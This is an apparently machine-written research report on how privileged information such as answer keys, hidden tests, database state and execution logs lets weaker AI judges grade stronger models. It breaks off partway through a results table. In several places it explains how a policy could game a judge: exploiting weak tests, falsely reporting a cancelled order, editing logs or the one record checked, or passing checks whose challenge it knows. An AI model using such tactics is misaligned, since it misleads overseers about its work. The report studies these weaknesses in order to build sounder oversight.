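# Privileged information as a substitute for capability in AI judges

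## What does it mean for a judge to know something the judged model does not?

An AI judge is a language model or program that reads another model's output and returns a verdict or score. The model being judged is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Most judges see only the question and the policy's answer. Others also have the answer key, tests the policy never saw, a view of the database the policy was supposed to change, or a log of the commands the policy ran. These are examples of privileged information, which is information about the task or its outcome that the judge has and the policy does not. A judge with this information is called informed, and the same judge without it is called uninformed. Privileged information is of practical interest because it might let a fairly weak judge give sound verdicts on a much stronger policy.

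### What a judge does, and how it errs

Using a large language model (LLM) to grade answers is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", a name that comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes three formats, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or does either with a reference solution. Human grading is slow and expensive, and GPT-4, the best judge at the time, already agreed with human preferences on chat answers about as often as people agreed with each other. But according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), judges are sensitive to the order of the answers and prefer their own writing, and a judge can be highly repeatable and still disagree with people.

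*FairJudge* (2026) treats a judge as a function of three inputs: the material to evaluate, a context such as a rubric or a reference, and a mode (one answer at a time, or two side by side). Privileged information enters through the context, so an experimenter can hold everything else fixed and measure its effect. Rubrics are a borderline case because some only instruct the judge, for example to look for a polite tone, while others list the facts a correct answer must contain and so give the judge part of the answer.

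A judge can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is bad work that the judge accepts, and a false negative is good work that it rejects. Suppose a judge reads 100 answers, 80 of them right and 20 wrong:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The judge makes 8 false positives and 4 false negatives, so its accuracy is 88%. This overstates its ability, since a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would reach 80%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on right and wrong answers. This judge accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 77.5%, compared with 50% for the judge that accepts everything.

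Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in a different way. If the judge accepted 84% of answers at random, it would still match the truth in 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.704 of cases. Kappa divides the judge's improvement over that level by the largest improvement possible: (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. Zero is chance level and 1 is full agreement. In *PRBench* (2025), the kappa between two human experts who applied the same criteria to professional questions was 0.589. A judge can also have lower raw agreement but a higher kappa. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 86.7% of labels, slightly less than the 88% in the table above, but their kappa was 0.71 because less agreement was expected by chance.

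Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that kappa is the wrong measure where the truth is known, because it changes with the mix of cases. If the judge in the example, with the same 95% and 60% success rates, grades a policy that is right 95% of the time, its kappa drops to about 0.44 while its balanced accuracy stays at 77.5%. They also show that an imperfect judge shrinks the differences between models. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad work. Here that difference is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, so two policies that are really 10 points apart look 5.5 points apart. Their argument is about comparing models. For a judge that supplies training rewards, balanced accuracy may be too lenient on false positives, because it weighs both kinds of error equally.

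### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning with a judge, the policy writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. GRPO, a common algorithm of this type, uses only the differences in score within a group, so a group whose answers all receive the same reward provides no training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which samples eight responses per question, therefore tracks how often this happens. A verdict can be as simple as the ones in *Grad2Reward* (2026), where the judge outputs True or False on one criterion at a time and each True earns a fixed number of points. Nothing in this process checks the judge, so if it accepts some kind of bad answer, training makes that kind of answer more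 common. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up without the policy doing what the reward was meant to measure.

Where the task allows, developers replace the judging model with a mechanical check, a method known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name. Its reward function is short:

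v(x, y) = α if the answer y to the prompt x is correct, and 0 otherwise.

Training maximises v(x, y) minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the initial model. *Tulu 3* set α to 10 and used roughly 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with recorded answers, and half were instructions with constraints that a function could test. For the school-level word problems, the program extracted the last number in the response and compared it with the recorded answer.

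That program could not have solved any of the problems. It has almost no ability and can judge a response only because it has the recorded answer, which makes it the limiting case of privileged information substituting for capability.

The method has since spread well beyond mathematics. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists proof checkers for formal logic, unit tests for code, database lookups for factual questions and the final result for games. It says these rewards avoid the errors of a learned reward model, except that incorrect solutions can still pass the check, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. That is also reward hacking in the sense used here, so the exception is a large one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that these rewards require tasks a program can check, which mostly excludes open-ended helpfulness.

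### Why a weaker judge is a problem

Without the answer key, a judge needs enough ability to solve the problem itself or find the fault in someone else's solution. The capability gap is the difference between how well the policy and the judge do the task unaided. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how a language model rejects sound arguments and misses flawed ones when it checks work near the limit of its own competence. The wider the gap, the more of the policy's work lies near or above that limit.

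Developers run into the gap for two reasons. Whoever trains the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to judge it with. And even where a stronger judge exists, price counts, since training calls for a verdict on every sampled answer. (Price matters in evaluation as well: the *PRBench* team found several judges about equally good and picked o4-mini because it was cheaper to query.)

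A judge can also misjudge answers to a problem it is able to solve. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misjudged answers to elementary math questions that it answered correctly when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it. One of their remedies was to have the judge work with a reference solution.

### Four forms of privileged information

The information that judges use in practice comes in four main forms.

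- A reference answer is an answer held to be correct, which the judge uses for comparison. Example: the judge of a competition problem has the official result, 204, and looks for it at the end of the policy's solution.
- Hidden tests are checks that run on submitted work and that the policy could not see while doing it. Example: a policy submits a sorting function, and a test that it never saw calls the function on an empty list.
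- Environment state is the actual condition of the files, databases or applications on which an agent acted (an agent being a policy that takes actions as well as writing text). Example: an agent reports that it has cancelled a customer's order, and the judge looks the order up.
- An execution log is a record of the agent's actions and their results, written by the surrounding system. Example: an agent claims that it ran the test suite before submitting, and the log contains no such command.

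A reference answer can be in a different language from the work being judged. In *Gained In Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason in 18 languages, including some, such as Swahili, that their judge might handle poorly. The judge was given an English reference response, which the model being trained did not see, and picked which of two answers came closer to it. This made the judge's task more like translation than like assessing reasoning in an unfamiliar language. Each answer's reward included the share of its comparisons it won.

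Execution logs fit the definition a little loosely. The agent took the actions and their results appeared in its context, so the log contains little that the agent never had. The log still helps because the judge can check the agent's report against a record the agent doesn't control. That advantage disappears if the agent can edit the log.

Information is privileged when the judge has it and the policy does not, so the same file can gain or lose that status. An answer key that leaks into the policy's training data is still correct, but it no longer gives the judge any advantage.

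### What privileged information is not

A tool such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine lets a judge do things it could not do before, on any task where the tool applies, and the policy can usually have the same tool. Privileged information concerns one particular task and is useless on the next. A judge needs an interpreter to run hidden tests, but with an interpreter and no tests it can learn very little about whether the code does what the user wanted. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead groups a verifier's domain knowledge and available tools into a single "information state". That is reasonable for a theory of which questions a verifier can ask, but less helpful for finding out whether knowledge can substitute for ability, since a tool is a form of ability.

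A different remedy is to call in a stronger judge. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which a weak verifier accepts answers it scores very high, rejects those it scores very low, and passes the rest to a strong verifier. This saves money, but it closes the capability gap by adding capability, so it requires a strong verifier.

### Derivable and observational information

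The four forms of privileged information differ in whether a solver could work them out from the task itself. Some information is derivable, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, which a capable enough solver could find unaided. Other information is observational, such as the current contents of a database. Someone has to look it up, because no amount of reasoning from the task text would supply it. The distinction and both labels are this report's own, not standard terms.

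Reference answers are mostly derivable, except for answers to plain factual questions, such as the date a company filed its accounts. Hidden tests are derivable to the extent that they follow from the specification. A good engineer could write most of them from the same specification the policy received, but not a test that requires a convention missing from it. Environment state and execution logs are observational.

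The closest match in the literature is the distinction that the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* draws between auxiliary information, such as a critique of a solution, and privileged information. People know how to produce auxiliary information from the problem and the solution alone, but they do not know how to produce privileged information that way. The post assumes throughout that the problem and the solution together determine whether the solution is correct. Under that assumption, all privileged information can in principle be derived from them, and the judge lacks only the means to compute it. The assumption holds for competition mathematics but not for the agent that says it cancelled an order, because the same report can be true in one case and false in another.

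A stronger judge needs derivable information less, and a stronger policy is more likely to work it out for itself. Neither is true of observational information. Even a very capable judge can only guess what is in the database if it has no access to it.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "privileged information" is older than language models. *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (2013) recounts that Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, first proposed the idea as "master-class" learning, in which a teacher passes hidden information to a student, and later renamed it. Vapnik and Vashist developed the idea and its algorithms in *A new learning paradigm* (2009). An ordinary learning program receives pairs (x, y), where x is a description and y is its correct label. In Vapnik's version, it receives triplets (x, x\*, y), where x\* is extra material from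 the teacher, such as an explanation, a comment or a comparison. The program must still learn to predict y from x alone, because x\* is available only during training.

*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives three examples. A program that predicts the outcome of surgery from data available beforehand can train on records of complications during and after past operations. A program that classifies biopsy images can train with pathologists' written reports on them. A program that forecasts an exchange rate can train on historical data that include how the rate later moved. These examples include both kinds of privileged information distinguished above. A good enough reader of the image could write the pathologist's report, but nobody could deduce the complications from the data available before surgery. Stranger material also works. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012),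 a set of slides on the 2009 paper, describes an experiment on telling handwritten fives from eights in which the privileged information was an expert's poetic descriptions of the digits, scored for qualities such as aggressiveness and stability.

A teacher's extra information can let the student learn from fewer examples. In the ideal case, the teacher tells the student how badly the best possible rule does on each training example. The bound on the student's excess error then shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of examples, instead of 1/√ℓ. By Vapnik and Izmailov's figures, 320 examples then give a bound of the same order as 100,000 would without this help. Real teachers don't know how badly the best rule does on each example, so they must supply something from which the student can estimate it. *On the Theory of Learnining with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik,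 2010) therefore derives a faster rate only under stated conditions on the extra data, which must be more than true and relevant.

Vapnik's student sees x\* during training, whereas a policy trained with an informed judge never sees the reference answer, only the judge's score. In both cases, the extra information is available only during training. *Rethinking Verifiability* observes that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards relies on information that will be missing when the policy faces new problems. Sutawika and colleagues cite the 2009 paper as the source of their term.

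In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to verify. Other tasks, like adding two 900-digit numbers, are about equally hard both ways. For some, proposing an answer is easier than checking it. Anybody can invent a diet, but it takes years to find out whether it works. Wei's important point for AI judges is that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. An answer key makes checking a competition problem trivial, and test cases with ample coverage let people check code without reading it. The help can also be partial. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones settles many answers, but the obscure ones still have to be looked up.

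Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", which says that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His main evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed. He acknowledges that benchmarks that are hard to check would have struggled to become popular, which weakens the inference somewhat. The point about advance work does not depend on the law, but the sudoku example leaves out the effort that this work can take. A checker can verify any sudoku solution from the rules, without privileged information, whereas somebody has to produce an answer key by solving the problem or going and looking for the answer.

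## Why can knowing something replace being able to work it out?

The program that graded word problems for *Tulu 3* needed almost no ability because it had the recorded answers. An answer key could give a judge facts it had no way to find, or save it the work of finding facts it could have found itself. A judge can also use a secret that has nothing to do with the answer, such as a random choice of what to check.

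### When good and bad work look the same

Suppose an agent reports that an order was cancelled, using the same words whether or not the cancellation went through. A judge that sees only the report and accepts it when it is true will also accept it when it is false.

The general form of this argument is the data-processing inequality from information theory. Let Y be whether the work is good, X what the judge sees, and V the verdict. The judge computes V from X, so V depends on Y only through X. The mutual information I(Y; V), which measures how much the verdict reduces uncertainty about Y, then satisfies

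I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; X).

More reasoning can bring the left side closer to the right side, but it cannot raise the right side, which is zero for the cancelled order. Background knowledge doesn't raise it either. A judge that knows a third of cancellations fail can give the right odds, but it can't tell which ones failed.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a theory of evaluation on the same point. It describes a judge by the cases the judge cannot tell apart. Cases that look the same to the judge form a cell, and the cells partition all possible cases. Everything the judge computes, including its verdict, is the same for every case in a cell. In Mahran's worked example, a case is a solution with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty cases. A judge that reads only the final answer has ten cells, each with one valid and one flawed solution.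 No rubric about the final answer, however long, can split these cells. A second judge that reads only the reasoning has two cells, but the two judges together separate all twenty cases.

Another monitor therefore adds something only if it separates at least one pair of cases that all the existing monitors confuse. Ten copies of the same judge add nothing over one copy, and a panel of similar judges adds little. (Repeated verdicts can still average out a judge's random errors, which the theory leaves aside.) A database query that returns only "active" or "cancelled" meets the condition, although it requires almost no ability.

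The theory also covers a policy that writes some of what the judge reads. Suppose the policy writes a report and the judge compares it with a log. The policy can then pass off one situation as another only if the log is the same in both. If the log contains no cancellation request, the judge can reject the policy's claim to have sent one. If the log shows a request but not the order number, the policy can still falsely claim to have cancelled the right order. Mahran attaches two conditions to this result: the judge must actually check the records against each other, and the policy's actions must not disturb the log. Under those conditions, a log that the policy cannot write gives the judge independent evidence. Asking the policy to explain itself does not add independent evidence, because the policy also writes the explanation.

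*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) proves a related result about fabricated facts. Suppose a model is asked what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. In one possible world the study exists, and in another it doesn't. If checking takes more resources than the supervisor has, a plausible answer looks the same to the supervisor in both worlds and earns the same reward. Training on that reward can't teach a model to answer in one world and abstain in the other. This holds for models of any size, but only where the supervisor's observations are identical. In practice, fabrications often leave some trace in the text. In the paper's tests, response length separated fabrications from real knowledge with an AUC of 0.63 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and combinations of textual cues never got above 0.70. The model's uncertainty over each token as it wrote, which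 the text doesn't show, reached 0.757. The proof therefore covers only a limiting case, but text alone was weak evidence even outside that case.

Experiments with judges point the same way. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges, whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, the same outputs with and without the material those outputs had to be consistent with. In one case, an assistant told a user that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

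In aggregate, weaker judges with the source document outperformed stronger judges without it. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against source documents, the best judge without the source had a balanced accuracy of 58.7%, and the worst judge with it had 77.5%. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked the errors, the most capable judge without the source had an F1 score of 0.217, and a mid-tier judge with it scored 0.336, which is still poor. (F1 combines the share of real errors that a judge finds with the share of its reported errors that are real.) Kumar and colleagues had also committed in advance to numerical predictions, but only 32 of the 81 clauses they tested met their criteria. The results therefore support the contrast between informed and uninformed judges much more than any formula for the size of that contrast.

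In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), judges that saw only a system's outputs did not know whether somebody had tampered with the system, for instance by swapping its model for another. Among these judges, a rule-based scorer accepted 88.6% of the tampered outputs, the small open model Qwen3-8B accepted 89.3%, and GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%. A separate check on the system's identity accepted none. A tampered system can still write good answers, and a better judge of quality presumably recognises more of them, so these results don't show that ability makes judges worse in general. When the tampering did show in the outputs, a judge could catch some of it. Strict scoring accepted only 38.3% of outputs after a swap to a model less than a quarter of the size.

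How much could an extra source of evidence help? Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive an upper limit. Let X be what an ideal monitor already has and Z the extra evidence. The monitor's accuracy then rises by at most

√(2 · I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that Z adds about Y for a monitor that already has X, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Evidence worth 0.02 nats can add at most 20 percentage points, and evidence worth nothing adds nothing. From half a nat upwards the limit is 100 points or more and so rules nothing out. The paper's Z is a model's written reasoning, but the inequality holds for any extra evidence.

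### An answer key that adds no information

By this limit, an answer key adds no information for a question like "What is 4,871 × 6,203?" The question already determines the answer, 30,214,813, so a judge that has the question and the policy's answer has all the information needed to grade it, and an ideal judge gains nothing from the key. Yet a script that cannot multiply needs the key to grade at all, and grades perfectly once it has it. The partition theory also fails to account for this difference in ability. It places no limit on a judge that reads the whole text, because such a judge can tell any two different texts apart even if it can't do the arithmetic. Mahran therefore treats telling cases apart as necessary for competence but not sufficient.

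Shannon's measure of information takes no account of the effort of extracting it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a reader of limited ability can get from a message. They represent the reader by a set 𝒱 of prediction rules that it is able to use. Each rule f takes a message x, or no message (∅), and returns a probability for each possible value y of the unknown. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under its best rule:

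H_𝒱(Y | X) = the minimum over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[x](y)]

(strictly an infimum, since a best rule may not exist). H_𝒱(Y | ∅) is the same quantity without a message. The usable information in X about Y is the reduction in uncertainty:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's mutual information. For a limited reader, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so in Shannon's sense it is as informative as the plain text. A reader who cannot break the cipher gets almost no usable information from it. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though, by the data-processing inequality, it cannot create Shannon information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats this conflict as one of three apparent paradoxes in information theory,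 and proposes instead to measure what a bounded observer can learn from a body of data.

A judge already has the question and the policy's answer, so the relevant quantity is what the key adds to them. *Conditional probing* (2021), a paper on what neural networks' internal representations contain, supplies the formula. If B is what the reader already has and Z is the new message, then

I_𝒱(Z → Y | B) = H_𝒱(Y | B) − H_𝒱(Y | B, Z).

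Suppose half of the policy's products are right, and 𝒱 contains rules for comparing numbers digit by digit but none that distinguish right products from wrong ones without the key. Without the key, the judge can do no better than assign a probability of one half each time, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The key removes that uncertainty, so it adds one bit, the most that any message can add to a yes-or-no verdict. For an unlimited reader, the first term on the right is already zero, so the same key adds nothing.

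Xu and colleagues also point out that there can be much more usable information in one direction than in the other. Modern cryptography assumes that some functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. This suggests that answer keys can be made easily by starting from the answer and building the question, as well as by solving the problem or looking the answer up. For example, someone who encrypts a message knows the plain text even if they can't break the cipher.

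The definition idealizes the judge by assuming that it applies the best rule available to it and can always ignore a message, so usable information is never negative. Real judges may not meet either assumption. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, giving the judge a correct reference summary alongside the source article removed most of the precision the judge had gained from the article.

Anwar and colleagues divide a real monitor's shortfall into two parts. An information gap arises when the monitor misreads what a model's reasoning implies about its output. An elicitation error arises when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it knew exactly what the output was. A judge with an answer key can still make an error of the second kind. For example, if it does not recognise 1/√2 and √2/2 as the same number, it will reject a right answer that is written differently in the key.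 So the key lets the judge grade a problem it can't solve, but the judge must still be able to compare answers.

### Challenges the policy cannot foresee

A judge can also gain an advantage from a secret it makes up itself. Freivalds' 1977 check of matrix multiplication is a simple example. A policy has to multiply two n × n matrices, A and B.

1. The policy submits a matrix C and claims that C = AB.
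2. The judge makes a vector r by tossing a coin for each of its n entries, which are 0 or 1.
3. The judge multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r.
4. It accepts if A(Br) = Cr.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes about n² operations, while the ordinary way of multiplying two matrices takes about n³. A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. The judge misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. If all the coin tosses are fixed except the one for entry j of r, changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes entry i of Dr by a nonzero amount, so entry i cannot be zero in both cases. The judge therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2. After 20 rounds with fresh vectors, that probability is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For n = 1,000, those 20 rounds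 take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing AB in the ordinary way.

A policy that knows r beforehand can pass with a wrong product. For 2 × 2 matrices and r = (1, 1), it can take the correct product, add 1 to the top-left entry and subtract 1 from the top-right entry, and the changes cancel in Cr. The policy doesn't have to multiply the matrices, because it can compute A(Br) with as little computation as the judge and submit any C for which Cr equals A(Br). If n is above 20, a policy that knows all 20 vectors can pass all 20 rounds with a wrong product, because the errors in each row of C have to satisfy only 20 equations in more than 20 unknowns.

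The judge has to keep the vector secret only until the policy has submitted C, and can publish it after that. Reusing a secret vector would be unwise, because repeated verdicts can leak it. Hidden tests for code also depend on secrecy, because a policy that knew the tests could write code for those cases alone. But a typical test suite has no guarantee like Freivalds' bound, which covers every possible wrong matrix.

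Freivalds' check saves the judge work that it could have done itself. A secret can also let a judge check claims that it has no efficient way to settle. Complexity theorists study this under the name of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The standard example concerns two graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The prover claims that they are really different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Sudan and Oshman (2009), in *Advanced Complexity Theory*, a set of lecture notes, describe the protocol:

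1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover replies with which graph it came from.
3. The verifier accepts if the reply is right.

If the graphs differ in more than their labels, a powerful enough prover always gets it right. If only their labels differ, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover is right half the time, and its chance of being right in all 20 rounds is again about one in a million. The verifier can check the reply because it built the question from the answer. Here the indistinguishability argument applies to a lying prover, which faces two cases that look identical. Its ability doesn't help it tell them apart, but seeing the verifier's coin flip would give it the answer.

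Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that a verifier can use public coins, which the prover sees, to check any class of statements it can check with private coins, which it hides from the prover, so the verifier's secret is not indispensable here.

Arnon and Rothblum explain the conversion on the same graph problem in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*. It works by counting the messages the verifier might have sent. Suppose each graph has six points and no symmetries, so shuffling its labels gives 720 different versions. There are then 1,440 possible messages if the two graphs differ, and 720 if they are the same. The verifier openly draws a random hash function, which assigns each message a number in some range, and a random target number. The prover has to find a possible message that hashes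 to the target, and prove it is possible by giving the coin toss and shuffle that produce it. With 4,096 possible hash values, a prover can do this at least 28% of the time if the graphs differ, and at most 18% of the time if they are the same. Repeating the test enough times distinguishes the two cases.

The cost of the conversion falls on the honest prover. In the private version it only has to recognise a graph, but in the public version it has to search for a message with the right hash. In general, its running time grows faster than any polynomial. Arnon and Rothblum show that, if one-way functions exist, no general conversion that treats the original protocol as a black box can keep every efficient prover efficient. (One-way functions are the easy-to-compute, hard-to-reverse functions on which cryptography depends.)

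Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem concerns which statements have some public-coin proof, so it does not mean an AI judge can safely reveal a given secret. The graph protocol is worthless if the prover sees the coin before replying, so a verifier with only public coins has to use a different protocol. That protocol still depends on the prover being unable to predict the hash function or the target. Similarly, the judge in Freivalds' check can draw r publicly once it has C. These checks require a challenge that the policy cannot predict before it commits itself. Keeping the challenge secret throughout is one way to ensure this, and it often takes less work for the honest prover. The theorem also assumes that the prover and verifier start from the same input and argue about a mathematical property of it, so it does not apply to a judge that can look into a database when the policy cannot.

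### Predictions for derivable and observational information

The formula for usable information gives a rough idea of how an answer key's value changes as judges improve. Suppose half of the policy's answers are right, and every judge can compare an answer with the key without error. If a judge without the key is right with probability p on each answer, and is correctly calibrated about it, the key removes −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of uncertainty. This falls from one bit at p = 1/2 to zero at p = 1. By contrast, if an agent succeeds in cancelling half of all orders and writes the same report either way, looking up the order is worth one bit to every judge.

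| Judge's accuracy on the mathematics without the key | Value of the answer key | Value of looking up the order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 70% | 0.88 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

These numbers are idealised, but they lead to a testable prediction. A reference answer should help most on problems the judge cannot solve, and its benefit should shrink towards zero as the judge becomes able to solve them. The benefit of environment state should not shrink in this way, except where the agent's text contains hints about the outcome that a better judge can detect.

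A strong policy can reconstruct derivable information, which matters more when the information covers only part of the task. A policy that works out the complete answer to a mathematics problem has solved the problem, so the judge loses nothing by accepting the answer. But if a policy works out which tests a programmer would write, it can do the part of the task they cover and neglect the rest. Stronger policies should therefore erode the advantage of hidden tests more than that of complete answer keys, at least where the tests follow from the specification.

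Observational information should keep its value as judges and policies improve, provided that someone controls who can read and write it. For an execution log, only write access matters much. For a database, both matter, because an agent with read access can fit its report to what the judge will find there, and an agent with write access can change the one record the judge looks up and leave the rest of the task undone.

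A random challenge like Freivalds' vector has some properties of each kind of privileged information. Like an answer key, it loses its value to a judge that can easily multiply the matrices itself. But even the strongest policy cannot deduce it from the task, because the judge draws it only after the policy has answered.

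## How much capability can a reference answer replace?

In theory, a reference answer helps a judge most on problems the judge cannot solve. Researchers have tested this by having the same judge grade the same answers with and without a reference. The usefulness of a reference also depends on the alternative, usually a more capable judge without one.

### Judging a strong policy without a reference

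*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) had 15 language models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then judge each other's solutions without a reference. The models ranged from one with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and most date from 2024. The judges accepted most right answers, whichever model wrote them, but were much less reliable at catching wrong answers, especially those from strong models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. This comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems.

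The paper's case studies suggest a reason. Weak policies contradicted themselves, which a judge can notice without knowing the answer. Strong policies tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, even judges that were good at solving problems themselves levelled off at about 65% balanced accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also used judges to filter a policy's answers. When the policy was Qwen2.5-72B, filtering raised the share of right answers by at most 10 percentage points, and GPT-4o did little better as the filter than the small Qwen2.5-7B. The judges often wrote their own solution and compared the policy's answer with it, in effect using it as a reference. On hard problems that solution was more likely to be wrong, so they rejected right answers.

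Statistics can't fully make up for a weak judge either. Suppose a developer only wants to know how often a policy is right. People label a random sample of its answers, the judge grades many more, and the developer uses the labelled sample to correct for the judge's errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the policy, no such correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

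A simple case shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose the policy gets 90 of 100 answers right, and 90% of the judge's verdicts are correct. The most informative judge with that accuracy rejects all 10 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10 right ones. If the judge's verdicts are unlimited, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between verdict and truth. That fraction is 0.44 here, so 56 labels with the judge are as useful as 100 without it. As both accuracies approach 100%, the saving approaches one half.

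Reference answers avoid this limit by making the judge more accurate than the policy. They can also require less human effort than labels, because one reference can be used to judge every answer to a question, from any policy, while a label covers only a single answer.

Judges without a reference also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In experiments covering three languages, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested how much judge models knew about a task and then how the presence and position of a reference in the prompt affected their verdicts. Their main conclusion is the title of the paper, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Other studies found the same tendency. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best judges were acceptances of wrong answers. In *OSReward* (2026), a study of judges that assess computer-using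 agents, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges.

A reference can make judges too strict instead of too lenient. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that graded 624 answers against references alone wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

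### The same judge with and without the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured most directly how much a reference answer helps a judge. The models it tested date from 2024 or just after, so the scores are outdated, but the design lets us compare the effects of information and capability on the same answers.

They used 200 questions. Forty came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark, and the team corrected the reference answers for these. The other 160 were new questions on business and finance, which experts spent about an hour each creating. Six models answered every question, which gave 1,200 responses. Three analysts with finance degrees labelled each response, marking it wrong if it contained any error. The team dropped responses without a clear verdict and kept 1,036 for single grading. They also formed 604 pairs,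 each with one right and one wrong response to the same question.

Five of the six models then served as judges under three main conditions:

- The judge had no reference.
- The judge had its own answer to the question as a reference.
- The judge had a correct human-written solution, including the working.

A judge's own answer adds no outside information, so this condition shows the effect of extra effort alone. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the analysts.

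| Judge | Single, no reference | Single, own answer | Single, human reference | Pairs, no reference | Pairs, own answer | Pairs, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

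In single grading, every judge with a human reference agreed with the analysts better than any judge without one. Qwen 2.5 7B reached an agreement of 0.63 with the human reference, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 using its own answer as the reference, and the 95% intervals (0.05 either side) do not overlap. GPT-4o had answered about 70% of the 200 questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B about half, so the human reference more than made up for a capability gap of about 19 percentage points.

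The result for pairs is weaker. With the human reference, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.56, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o with no reference and 0.64 for GPT-4o when it first worked out its own answer. The intervals overlap in both comparisons. So the small judge with a reference was not clearly better than the large judge with its own answer.

The team also knew which questions each judge had answered correctly when taking the test itself, which makes it possible to check the prediction that a reference matters most where the judge can't solve the problem. The kappas below are for single grading.

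| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | Questions it got right: human reference | Questions it missed: no reference | Questions it missed: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
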